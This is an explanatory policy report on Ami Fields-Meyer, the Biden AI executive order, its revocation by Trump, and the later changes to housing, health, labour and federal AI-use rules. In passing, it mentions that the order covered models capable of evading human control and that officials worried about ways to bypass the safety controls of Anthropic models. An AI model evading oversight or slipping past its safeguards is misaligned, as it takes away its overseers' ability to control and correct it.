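# Ami Fields-Meyer on Trump's revocation of the Biden AI order

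## Fields-Meyer, the Biden order and its revocation

Ami Fields-Meyer is an American policy adviser and writer who worked in the White House from 2021 to 2024, partly as senior policy adviser to Vice President Kamala Harris. While there he worked on Executive Order 14110 (the Biden order), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 to govern how the United States develops and uses artificial intelligence. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. A president can issue one without a vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it the same way. Donald Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179 (the January 2025 order), which required agencies to review their work under the Biden order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy.

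Fields-Meyer argued against repealing the order while repeal was still a campaign promise. His fullest statement is *The AI Dangers of a Second Trump Presidency*, a July 2024 essay he wrote with Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. They warned that repeal would leave people harmed by AI to fend for themselves. He appears to have published nothing devoted to the revocation itself.

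### His part in the order

In 2024, Axios listed Fields-Meyer among the people who might shape technology policy in a Harris presidency. It reported that he had worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy before joining Harris's staff, and that he had left her office that spring after playing "a key role in AI policy". It said he had worked on civil liberties, deepfakes and consumer protection.

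His contributor page, Tech Policy Press's *Ami Fields-Meyer*, credits him with leading the development of the order's measures to protect vulnerable people from technological harms, securing over $200 million in philanthropic commitments for public-interest technology, and helping to negotiate "the first international AI agreement". A speaker's biography, National Fair Housing Alliance's *Ami Fields-Meyer*, says he led White House initiatives on civil rights, consumer protection and technology. Journalists confirm part of this. TIME, which interviewed him in July 2024, described him as a former White House adviser on AI who worked on the order, and FedScoop reported his post under Harris. Neither outlet attributed particular sections of the order to him, so the claim that he led the development of its protections rests on his own biographies.

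The credit does fit the office he worked in. In July 2023 Harris met civil rights, labor and consumer leaders. According to the White House, they told her about women who lost job interviews because of a biased algorithm and warehouse workers who skipped breaks because automated trackers monitored them. In London that November, two days after Biden signed the order, she asked whether it is not "existential for him" when an old man loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2024). Fields-Meyer was in the East Room for the signing and at the US Embassy in London for Harris's speech, according to his essay with Nelson.

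He has since become a senior fellow at the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, part of Harvard's Ash Center. He studies what technology policy would look like if it began with the needs of ordinary people. *Tech Policy that (Actually) Serves the People* poses the same question. The Fair Housing Alliance biography also lists *On Courage*, a book with the journalist Julia Angwin, and gives its publication date as 30 June 2026.

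### What the order required

The full order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Most of those pages are assignments to agencies, such as writing a report, publishing guidance or convening a task force, usually due within a year.

The main exception was section 4.2, which applied to private companies. A president's order ordinarily binds only the executive branch, so Biden needed a statute to reach them. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on industrial supply for national defense, and directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covers a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious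 security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. The company had to report its training plans and how it secured them, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) and how it protected them, and what its safety tests had found.

Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second and fast links within a single data center had to report those as well. At full capacity, such a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The section did not give the government power to block a model's release. Under a separate statute, which covers economic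 emergencies, Biden also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

The sections on workers, civil rights and consumers best match Fields-Meyer's biography. They worked differently, by requiring agencies to produce guidance, plans and reports. The Secretary of Labor had to publish best practices for employers, issue guidance on paying workers for all their hours when software monitors them, and advise federal contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring. The housing department had to explain how the Fair Housing Act applies to tenant screening. The health department had to publish a plan for the automated systems that states use to run public benefits, covering notice to recipients, checks for unjust denials and appeals to a human reviewer. The Attorney General had to give the president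 a report on AI in sentencing, bail, police surveillance and crime prediction.

Much of this had limited legal force. The order's definition of "agency" excluded independent regulators, so Biden could only encourage the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for instance, to consider having lenders check their models for bias. The best practices for employers were advisory. Section 13, in language standard to executive orders, ruled out any right that a person could enforce in court against the government. A tenant whom an algorithm had wrongly rejected could still sue under the Fair Housing Act, as before October 2023, but the order added no new grounds for a suit.

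Biden had more control over the government's own conduct. He told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to issue guidance on how agencies use AI, including minimum safeguards for uses that affect people's rights or safety. Agencies appointed chief AI officers, and Stanford researchers found better compliance with Biden's order than with Trump's first-term AI orders, according to Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden's AI executive order* (2025).

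### The revocation

Trump first promised repeal at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in late 2023, saying he would cancel the order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans "on day one" (Washington Examiner, *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*). The pledge then went into the Republican platform, which a party committee approved on 8 July 2024 and convention delegates adopted a week later (Ballotpedia, *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*). In the platform, Republicans called the order dangerous and wrote that it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology" (quoted in Defense One, 2024). The Trump campaign did not reply when the Associated Press asked for details.

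The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), signed on 20 January, revoked the Biden order in one line, item (ggg), between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) later gave the total revoked in January as 78 orders and memoranda. The January document's opening statement of purpose covers diversity programs, the border and climate policy but does not mention AI. The document also revoked two earlier Biden orders, one on racial equity and one on policing, that the AI order's civil rights sections had drawn on. Trump told two of his policy directors to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders.

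The January 2025 order gave that review a purpose specific to AI. Its text, in the Federal Register (2025), makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Three presidential advisers were to begin identifying at once the actions under the Biden order that stood in the way of that policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, as existing law allowed. OMB had 60 days to revise its two memos on government AI, and the advisers had 180 days to produce an AI Action Plan. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), lists the revocation of the Biden order among the effects of this second order, but the first order had revoked it three days earlier.

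The revocation on 20 January ended whatever depended on the order staying in force. The main loss was the reporting duty on developers of the largest models, which O'Brien and Parvini, in *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* (2025), called the one major piece still running. The White House AI Council lost its founding document, and agencies were no longer instructed to assess AI risks to critical infrastructure every year. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, told the same reporters that agencies had frozen their work on Biden's AI policies within days. It is hard to judge how much the loss of the reporting duty mattered in practice, because little is public about what companies had handed over. TIME had also pointed out in 2024 that most leading developers had separately promised governments, at a summit in Seoul, to share safety-test information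 voluntarily.

Finished work survived the revocation, because a document that an agency has issued under its own powers does not lapse when the president withdraws the instruction to write it. Reports already written remained, and OMB's memos stayed in force until OMB replaced them. A final rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programs, which Defense One counted among the order's results, remained in place until the health department changed it, which normally requires a public rulemaking. That requirement is presumably why the January 2025 order allows agencies to "propose" a rescission as well as carry one out. The AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, also outlasted the order. The administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to an update to BABL AI's *U.S. Vice President Announces AI Initiatives*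 (2023).

The revocation changed no statute. The Fair Housing Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the wage laws still applied to decisions made with AI after the revocation, and any president could still use the Defense Production Act again. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 is still in the US Code. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* reproduces the Code's editors' notes, which list the Biden order as revoked.

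Commentators that week tended to describe only one side of this. Nicole Gill, in Accountable Tech's *Statement on President Trump's Repeal of White House Order on AI* (2025), said that protections against AI fraud, housing discrimination and unsafe medical tools would disappear with the order. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, took nearly the opposite view in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025), saying that the order's work was complete "whether or not it's rescinded". Gill overstated the immediate loss, because the legal protection against housing discrimination was always in the statute and the repeal removed a presidential instruction to apply it to algorithms. Givens was right about the reports, but guidance lasts only as long as an agency wants to keep it, and Trump had just ordered agencies to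 reconsider theirs. The better guide is the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, which judged that repeal alone had "little substantive impact" and that the consequences would come from the review and the rewritten OMB memos.

### The case for revoking it

The White House gave three reasons for the revocation in its fact sheet of 23 January. It said that the Biden order put unnecessary burdens on companies that build and use AI, that those burdens would stifle innovation and cost the country its lead, and that American AI must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

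Supporters of the revocation outside government gave more detailed reasons for it. *Trump's Big, Bold AI Gamble* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called the order a top-down, one-size-fits-all measure that invited regulatory capture, in which established firms bend the rules to shut out rivals. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that officials should enforce existing law on AI and that the order created complex new burdens for small businesses. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen objected to government scrutiny based on computing power and feared that the United States would "hamstring" itself while China pressed ahead.

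But the order required little of companies directly. AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes it as applying mainly to government, and the Associated Press described it similarly in 2024. The reporting duty applied only to training runs so large that few companies could pay for them, which makes Szabo's small businesses a poor example. The critics also did not readily point to a harmful clause. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale and a supporter of the new administration, declined to name one when a reporter asked, and said he strongly agreed with parts of the order. The January 2025 order also does not identify a specific policy that was holding AI back.

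This is a better reply to the complaint about existing burdens than to worries about future ones. Biden had told officials to take steps toward making AI security guidelines mandatory for operators of critical infrastructure, and had invited independent regulators to consider new rules. A company reading those passages in 2023 could reasonably expect new obligations. The charge of ideology also has some basis in the text. Many of the civil rights provisions concern discrimination that was already unlawful, but Biden also asked for analysis of whether benefit systems produce "equitable" outcomes, a political aim his opponents did not share. The platform's link to free speech is weaker, since nothing in the order restricted speech.

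Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected instead to the use of an executive order. In *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, he argued that Biden should have worked with Congress first, and that acting alone had politicized the subject and derailed bipartisan momentum for a law. Nelson and Fields-Meyer said the White House had stepped in because Congress had not led. Like Thierer, though, Fields-Meyer saw value in federal legislation, which he told TIME in July 2024 "would bring a lot more stability to AI policy".

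## The 2024 warning about repeal, checked against events

Nelson and Fields-Meyer published their essay on 22 July 2024, the week after the Republican convention and the day after Biden left the presidential race, and already called Harris "the likely nominee". The piece is campaign writing by two former officials defending their own administration's work. They cited admiring coverage of the order from three newspapers and praise from civil rights leaders, and the only critics they addressed were Trump and his allies.

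### The argument

They argued that the White House had led on AI because Congress had not. It told agencies to "smartly deploy their existing authorities" against harms from the technology, from tenant-screening algorithms that turn away qualified renters to tools that might help someone engineer a dangerous pathogen. Repeal would withdraw that instruction. Meanwhile, they wrote, think tanks allied with Trump had drawn up plans to let the companies that build and profit from AI assess its safety. They summed up the Republican position for everyone else as "You're on your own". Their examples were a patient denied critical health benefits by an AI system, a worker whose employer uses automated tools to watch her or stifle her union, and a teenage girl whose classmates pass around a fake nude of her.

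The first half of this argument makes the second half harder to prove. If the order worked through powers that agencies already had, those powers survived repeal. To conclude "you're on your own", Nelson and Fields-Meyer also had to assume that a government willing to repeal the order would choose not to use those powers. They did not state this assumption. It was reasonable in July 2024, though not everyone shared it. Aaron Cooper of BSA, a software trade group, said that month in Fortune that he saw "a lot of similarity" between the Trump and Biden administrations' approaches to AI.

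They also called the pledge "a campaign promise to Big Tech". That has some basis, but the essay treats the technology industry as one bloc when it was divided over the order. The investor Ben Horowitz read the pledge aloud on a podcast, said it sounded like a good plan, and mentioned that he and Marc Andreessen had discussed the proposals with Trump at a dinner. But both men back young companies (though Andreessen also sat on Meta's board), and JD Vance had told a Senate hearing that he feared regulation would entrench the large incumbents.

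### Tenant screening

The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in renting because of race, religion, disability and several other characteristics. In April 2024 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) issued guidance on how the Act applies to companies that screen tenants. National Mortgage News' *HUD releases guidance on risk in using AI for advertising* connected the guidance with a directive from the previous year. Screening companies search credit, eviction and criminal records and send the landlord a report, often with a score or a recommendation. HUD (2024) explained that a company can give an AI model data on past tenants, some of whom landlords evicted, and the model finds whichever variables correlate with eviction and applies them to new applicants. Some reports included the number of phone numbers an applicant had had. HUD said that the Act applies whatever technology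 a landlord uses, and that a screening company can be liable even when the landlord makes the final decision. Two courts had already accepted the second point in certain circumstances.

Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful if it excludes one group more than others without good justification, regardless of intent. This matters here because screening software is unlikely to contain an instruction to reject Black applicants, so a renter who suspects bias will usually have to argue from the software's results.

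HUD has been abandoning that doctrine. In April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to stop relying on it (Executive Order 14281). That September, HUD directed its staff to prioritize cases with clear evidence of intentional discrimination, and the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a legal blog, concluded that disparate-impact claims were "seemingly off the table" for the rest of the administration. The following January, HUD (2026) proposed deleting its disparate-impact rule for the Fair Housing Act and leaving the question to the courts. The deletion was still a proposal in August, when HUD (2026) added a plan to drop the doctrine from its rules for recipients of federal money. Officials argued that liability for unintended effects pushes those recipients toward unconstitutional racial balancing.

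The fate of the April 2024 guidance on tenant screening is less clear. HUD's *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026) lists eight documents withdrawn the previous September. They include the companion guidance on advertising housing through digital platforms, issued the same day, but not the tenant-screening guidance. It is also not among the thirteen further withdrawals that Williams (2026) listed in July in *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents*. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an advocacy group, nonetheless says in *Trump Administration’s Actions That Are Worsening the Fair and Affordable Housing Crisis* (2026) that HUD withdrew guidance on housing technology "such as tenant screening". The group cites a 2023 Justice Department press release, among other items,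 so it may mean older documents.

HUD cited two deregulation orders from early 2025 for the withdrawals, and its retreat from disparate impact follows Executive Order 14281. Trump could have issued all three orders without revoking Biden's, and HUD did not give that revocation as a reason for any of these steps. Other regulators also withdrew guidance. Mark Metrey noted in a law blog that the withdrawn federal guidance included warnings about background reports that contain sealed, duplicate or outdated records, a common problem for renters.

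A rejected renter still has some recourse. HUD acknowledged in its withdrawal notice that she can sue in federal or state court within two years. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and HUD cannot overturn that ruling. In September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment and health care (NFHA, 2026).

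HUD says that it is enforcing the Act and has cut the backlog it inherited from Biden by 27%, and it points to recent charges and settlements over sexual harassment, disability, families with children and domestic violence. NFHA says that the administration has removed about 65% of the staff in HUD's fair housing office. Both claims could be true, and neither figure shows how HUD handles complaints about screening software. But most such complaints would depend on showing discriminatory results rather than intent, and HUD's stated priorities lie elsewhere. Nelson and Fields-Meyer were largely right that federal help would recede, though the revocation was at most a small part of the reason.

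### Health benefits and workplace surveillance

Disputes over AI and health coverage often concern Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that cover about half of the Americans on Medicare. The main federal safeguard there predates the Biden order. An April 2023 rule from the agency that runs Medicare required these plans to judge whether care is necessary based on each patient's circumstances. In February 2024, the agency told insurers that they could use software to predict how long a patient would need nursing care but could not end the care based on that prediction alone. Revoking the order did not change the rule. The order's main contribution on benefits was a nonbinding plan for state agencies.

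The administration's later decisions fit the warning better. In January 2026 Medicare began a trial in six states in which contractors use AI to help review requests for certain treatments before the program pays for them. The contractors earn a share of the money they save Medicare, which gives them a reason to deny requests, although a human clinician has to confirm each denial.

The health department also issued a final rule in 2026 that ends its use of disparate impact under Title VI, the civil rights law for programs that receive federal money, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). The rule could matter for AI, though it is not about AI. Since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, private citizens have been able to sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination, so claims about unintended effects depended on federal agencies.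 If a state's Medicaid software unintentionally wrongly rejects more Black applicants than white ones, an applicant can still appeal her own rejection, but she can no longer expect the health department to treat the pattern as a Title VI violation.

For workers, too, the clearest change was unrelated to the order. In an October 2022 memo, Jennifer Abruzzo, then general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, the independent agency that protects the right to organize, proposed a new test for electronic monitoring. The Board would presume that an employer had broken the law if its surveillance, taken as a whole, would tend to deter a reasonable employee from union activity. The Board had not adopted the test when William Cowen, the acting general counsel under Trump, withdrew the memo in February 2025. Abruzzo had written it a year before Biden signed his order, which did not bind the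 Board.

Federal labor law still forbids employers to spy on organizing, including with software. But workers lost a prosecutor who wanted to stretch the law to cover newer tools, and they would probably have lost her under any Republican president.

### Sexual deepfakes of teenagers

The forecast was wrong on this example. Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, and it covers both photographs and realistic AI fakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Congress also gave online platforms a year to set up a complaint system. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can penalize those that do not.

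The Biden order contained nothing this strong. It had asked the Commerce Department to report on ways to label synthetic images and prevent AI systems from generating sexual images of real people. A president cannot create a crime by executive order, so a teenager in this position needed Congress to pass a law. Congress did so under Trump, with a House vote of 409 to 2. Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced the bill in June 2024, a month before Nelson and Fields-Meyer wrote that such a girl would "just have to deal with it".

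She still has to find the images and report them, and the Act does not let her sue the person who made them. Civil liberties groups, by contrast, object that the 48-hour deadline encourages platforms to delete lawful material without checking it. Both criticisms concern how well a federal protection works, whereas the essay had predicted that there would be no federal protection.

### Safety assessment by developers

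Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the revocation immediately ended the reporting duty on developers of the largest models. Those developers could then decide what to tell the federal government beyond what they had voluntarily promised. This is close to what Nelson and Fields-Meyer had warned of. California filled part of the gap in September 2025 with a law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

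Nelson objected to the repeal on the day it happened. In *CAP’s Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*, a statement from the Center for American Progress, the liberal think tank where she was a senior fellow, she asked whether it had been "too much to ask AI developers for transparency" about safety testing, or to have federal agencies set standards against cybersecurity risks. She called the repeal "payback to Silicon Valley billionaires" with "no thoughtful replacement". She made the statement alone, and Fields-Meyer appears to have made no comparable one. Although the two had agreed the previous July, her words are not evidence of what he thought in January 2025.

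Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI for part of 2025, told Thompson in *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* that people sometimes exaggerate how much Biden's officials regulated. But he also thought they were "putting the scaffolding in place" for a much larger regulatory regime in a second Democratic term. If he is right, the essay's description of the order as "the nation's best hedge" against the risks of AI is more plausible as a claim about where the order was leading than about what it did.

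Cybersecurity concerns led the federal government to get involved in AI again. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that appeared to be good at finding software flaws. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) recounts that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about it. Trump was due to sign an order on advanced models on 21 May, with technology executives present. He called off the event, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China, and signed a version of the order without ceremony on 2 June.

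The June order lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before their release. Developers choose whether to take part. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). The White House stressed that it was not overseeing all new models and said that doing so would chill free speech and innovation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called it a step in the right direction, but he worried that the director of the National Security Agency would have too much discretion over which models qualify. He also worried that officials could use that discretion against companies they were fighting with.

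Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". The two orders differ more than his remark suggests. Biden's required companies to report the results of their own tests. Trump's lets officials test a model themselves, but only if the developer agrees. Neither order gave the government power to stop a release. The NYU center considered Trump's order the "sturdier foundation" for reviewing models, because it calls for a government benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

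Ten days later, the Commerce Department used another means, export controls, to restrict access to AI models. On 12 June, Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could have access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied to foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that night, Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The Associated Press described the controls as the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

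Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export license. Commerce has often sent such letters to chip firms about particular customers who might be involved in weapons programs. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found the method familiar but the breadth unprecedented. The government did not publish or explain the letter. Anthropic said officials were worried about ways to bypass the models' safety controls, and that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) questioned whether export law covers merely using an AI system. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the decision or needed to, according to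 S&P Global (2026).

Lutnick lifted the export controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and the company said access would return the next day (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). Officials did not make clear which changes had satisfied them (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

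These events count heavily against the prediction that Trump would leave safety to the industry. His administration took two leading models out of use for more than two weeks, much more than Biden's officials could have done under the reporting duty. But this was hardly the oversight that Nelson and Fields-Meyer wanted to keep. It applied to one company, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the government was singling it out. Just Security warned that unless the government considers broader safety rules, Commerce may have only one-off private directives to use. Nelson's complaint in January 2025 that developers needed "clear rules of the road" has therefore held up better than the essay's forecast that the government would step aside.

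## Rules for the government's own use of AI

Nelson and Fields-Meyer also gave the example of a disabled veteran who loses lifesaving benefits because of an algorithm. In this case, a federal agency makes the harmful decision itself. They wrote that the Biden order encouraged agencies to "lead by example" in using AI responsibly. OMB wrote the detailed rules in two memos in 2024, and Trump's OMB replaced both on 3 April 2025. Under the new rules, the veteran can still ask a human to review the decision, but the agency no longer has to tell him that it used AI.

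Harris announced the first memo on 28 March 2024. Maya Wiley, who leads a coalition of civil rights groups, said it put the principles of the White House's "AI Bill of Rights into practice across agencies", according to Common Dreams (2024). Fields-Meyer's documented link to the memo is through the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House science office published in October 2022. The Blueprint set out five nonbinding principles, including protection from algorithmic discrimination and access to a human alternative. Fields-Meyer, Nelson and the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler wrote the White House post introducing it, according to *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025). Friedler and Selbst found that the memo's drafters had reused some of the Blueprint's sentences, but they do not mention Fields-Meyer as a contributor to the memo. Friedler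 did contribute to the memo, so she is partly judging her own work when she and Selbst argue that much of it survived.

### The four memos

The Office of Management and Budget issued all four memos. Two cover how agencies use AI: Biden's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) and Trump's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025). The other two cover how agencies buy it: *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18, 2024) and its replacement, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025).

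OMB still had to issue such guidance after Trump revoked the Biden order, because Congress had required it in the AI in Government Act of 2020 and again in 2022. Trump had also signed an order on trustworthy government AI in December 2020, which Biden never rescinded, and the January 2025 order required OMB to revise its memos rather than scrap them.

This helps explain why the new memos resemble the old ones. Agencies still need a chief AI officer and, with some exceptions for defense and intelligence, a public inventory of their AI uses. They still have to apply minimum safeguards to their riskiest uses or stop using the AI. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* makes the same point, and Friedler and Selbst found the continuity more striking than the changes. That fairly describes the administrative structure, but the larger changes affect the people agencies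 make decisions about.

Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer defended the rewrite in a White House (2025) announcement. He said agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI largely because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

### The veteran's case under both sets of rules

Nelson and Fields-Meyer did not describe a real case, so suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses a machine-learning model to decide whose disability payments to reduce, and the model wrongly selects one veteran.

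The rules apply to the model under both memos. Under M-24-10 it would count as "rights-impacting", because its output is a principal basis for a decision about access to a critical government service. M-25-21 merges that category with "safety-impacting" AI into a single "high-impact" category, and its list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes decisions on continued eligibility for benefits. OMB dropped some other uses from the list, including election systems and most uses in education, but an agency may still have to treat them as high-impact under the general definition.

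Both memos exclude software that only follows rules written by people. If VA had used a fixed formula to cut the payment, neither memo would help the veteran, although most people would call the formula an algorithm.

An agency can also decide that a listed use does not meet the definition. Under Biden, only the chief AI officer could make that decision, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. Now another "appropriate agency official" can make it and notify the chief AI officer in writing. OMB receives the details if it asks. The agency must publish a summary in either case.

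Before VA could use the model, Biden's OMB required it to test the model in realistic conditions and write an impact assessment covering the model's purpose, risks and data quality. Someone who had not helped build the model then had to review the evidence. Trump's OMB kept all three steps and added a cost analysis and a signature from the official who accepts the risk. The signature could make it easier to establish who approved a bad system.

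OMB weakened the check for discrimination much more. Under M-24-10, VA had to measure whether the model performed significantly worse for some demographic groups and look for data that might stand in for race or another protected trait. It then had to reduce any disparity that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, and stop using the model for decisions if it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. M-25-21 still requires VA to consider effects on civil rights, plan for problems such as unlawful discrimination and monitor the model for violations. But VA no longer has to compare results between groups, and it could easily miss a disparity if it doesn't.

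REACH VET, a VA program, uses health records to identify veterans at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, raised concerns about the program's use of race as a variable and about possible inequitable or incorrect flags. A veteran whom the model overlooks probably receives no decision to appeal, so VA would have to find that kind of error through its own testing.

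M-24-10 required agencies to notify people when the use of AI led to a decision against them, and to tell them how to contact the agency and about any right to appeal. In March 2025 a coalition led by the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties organization, asked OMB to keep this requirement, but OMB dropped it. If VA cuts a veteran's payment, the veteran should still receive a letter, because veterans' law separately requires VA to explain its benefit decisions and how to challenge them. But the letter need not mention AI, so the veteran may not know to ask whether a model had the wrong data about them.

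The right to human review of a challenged decision survived almost intact. Biden's OMB required it "where practicable" for rights-impacting AI. Trump's OMB requires timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate" for all high-impact AI, including systems that previously counted only as safety-impacting. Under both versions, an agency can use its existing appeals process.

The veteran has lost the option of asking for a human decision-maker from the start. M-24-10 required agencies to offer that option where practicable, except when AI was used solely to detect fraud. If VA had cut his payment because a fraud model flagged him, he could not have opted out under Biden either.

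**Exceptions.** OMB used the same wording for waivers in both memos, although Langevin describes the new standard as more permissive. A chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The new memo does loosen the rules by exempting pilot programs. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer must certify it. Participants should be able to opt in or out, with notice, "when possible". The veteran could therefore have a better claim to notice in a pilot than in the finished program.

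Agencies had to meet the Biden requirements by 1 December 2024 unless OMB gave them an extension of up to a year. Trump's OMB replaced those requirements four months later and gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the new safeguards in place. If VA had cut the veteran's payment in the summer of 2025, it could have answered a complaint about missing safeguards by saying the deadline had not passed.

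OMB memos are instructions to agencies, and a person cannot ordinarily sue to enforce one. As under Biden, the veteran would have to rely on VA to follow the rules and on OMB to notice if it did not. Nelson and Fields-Meyer's prediction that he would have to deal with the problem himself was therefore too strong as a description of the written rules, though he now has less information to contest the decision with. Fields-Meyer appears to have made no public comment on the replacement memos.

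### When a contractor supplies the model

Agencies buy much of their AI, so the veteran's protection may also depend on what VA can require of a vendor. Under M-24-18, contracts for AI that affected rights had to require vendors, where appropriate, to give the agency the results of discrimination tests. Agencies also had to seek terms requiring vendors to report serious malfunctions, normally within 72 hours, and to help with notices and appeals.

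OMB left these specific terms out of M-25-22, but it still requires contracts to ensure compliance with the safeguards for high-impact AI and to let agencies test a system regularly. It also bars vendors from using nonpublic government data to train commercial models without the agency's consent. Goodman (2025), in *Accelerating AI in the US Government*, therefore goes too far in writing that the new purchasing memo "all but erases" the old one.

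In 2024 OMB said contracts must not stop agencies from disclosing how they test AI or what they find. The 2025 version adds the word "internally", so it protects only an agency's internal disclosure of a vendor's testing methods and results. A vendor could therefore negotiate a clause that keeps unfavorable results from the public, including the veteran and his lawyer.

The new purchasing rules also take longer to cover older contracts. Biden's OMB told agencies to make existing contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI comply with its rules by December 2024. M-25-22 applies to contracts that agencies put out for bids on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when agencies extend them. VA would still have to apply the safeguards in M-25-21 to a model it bought earlier, but it might lack the contractual right to obtain the information it needs to do so.

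### Whether agencies comply

When the 2025 memos came out, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that they kept the core requirements "on paper". He doubted agencies would implement them faithfully, and was especially worried that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting group, might not follow them.

Agencies published most of their compliance plans in September and October 2025, and Langevin compared four of them. The Department of Homeland Security, whose AI uses include border management and law enforcement, requires a written risk assessment for each waiver and reviews waivers annually. Neither it nor the General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's shared technology, disclosed whether it had granted any. The Department of Labor expected to grant none. It had created a form for assessing the impact of AI systems,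 but the assessment itself did not appear to be public.

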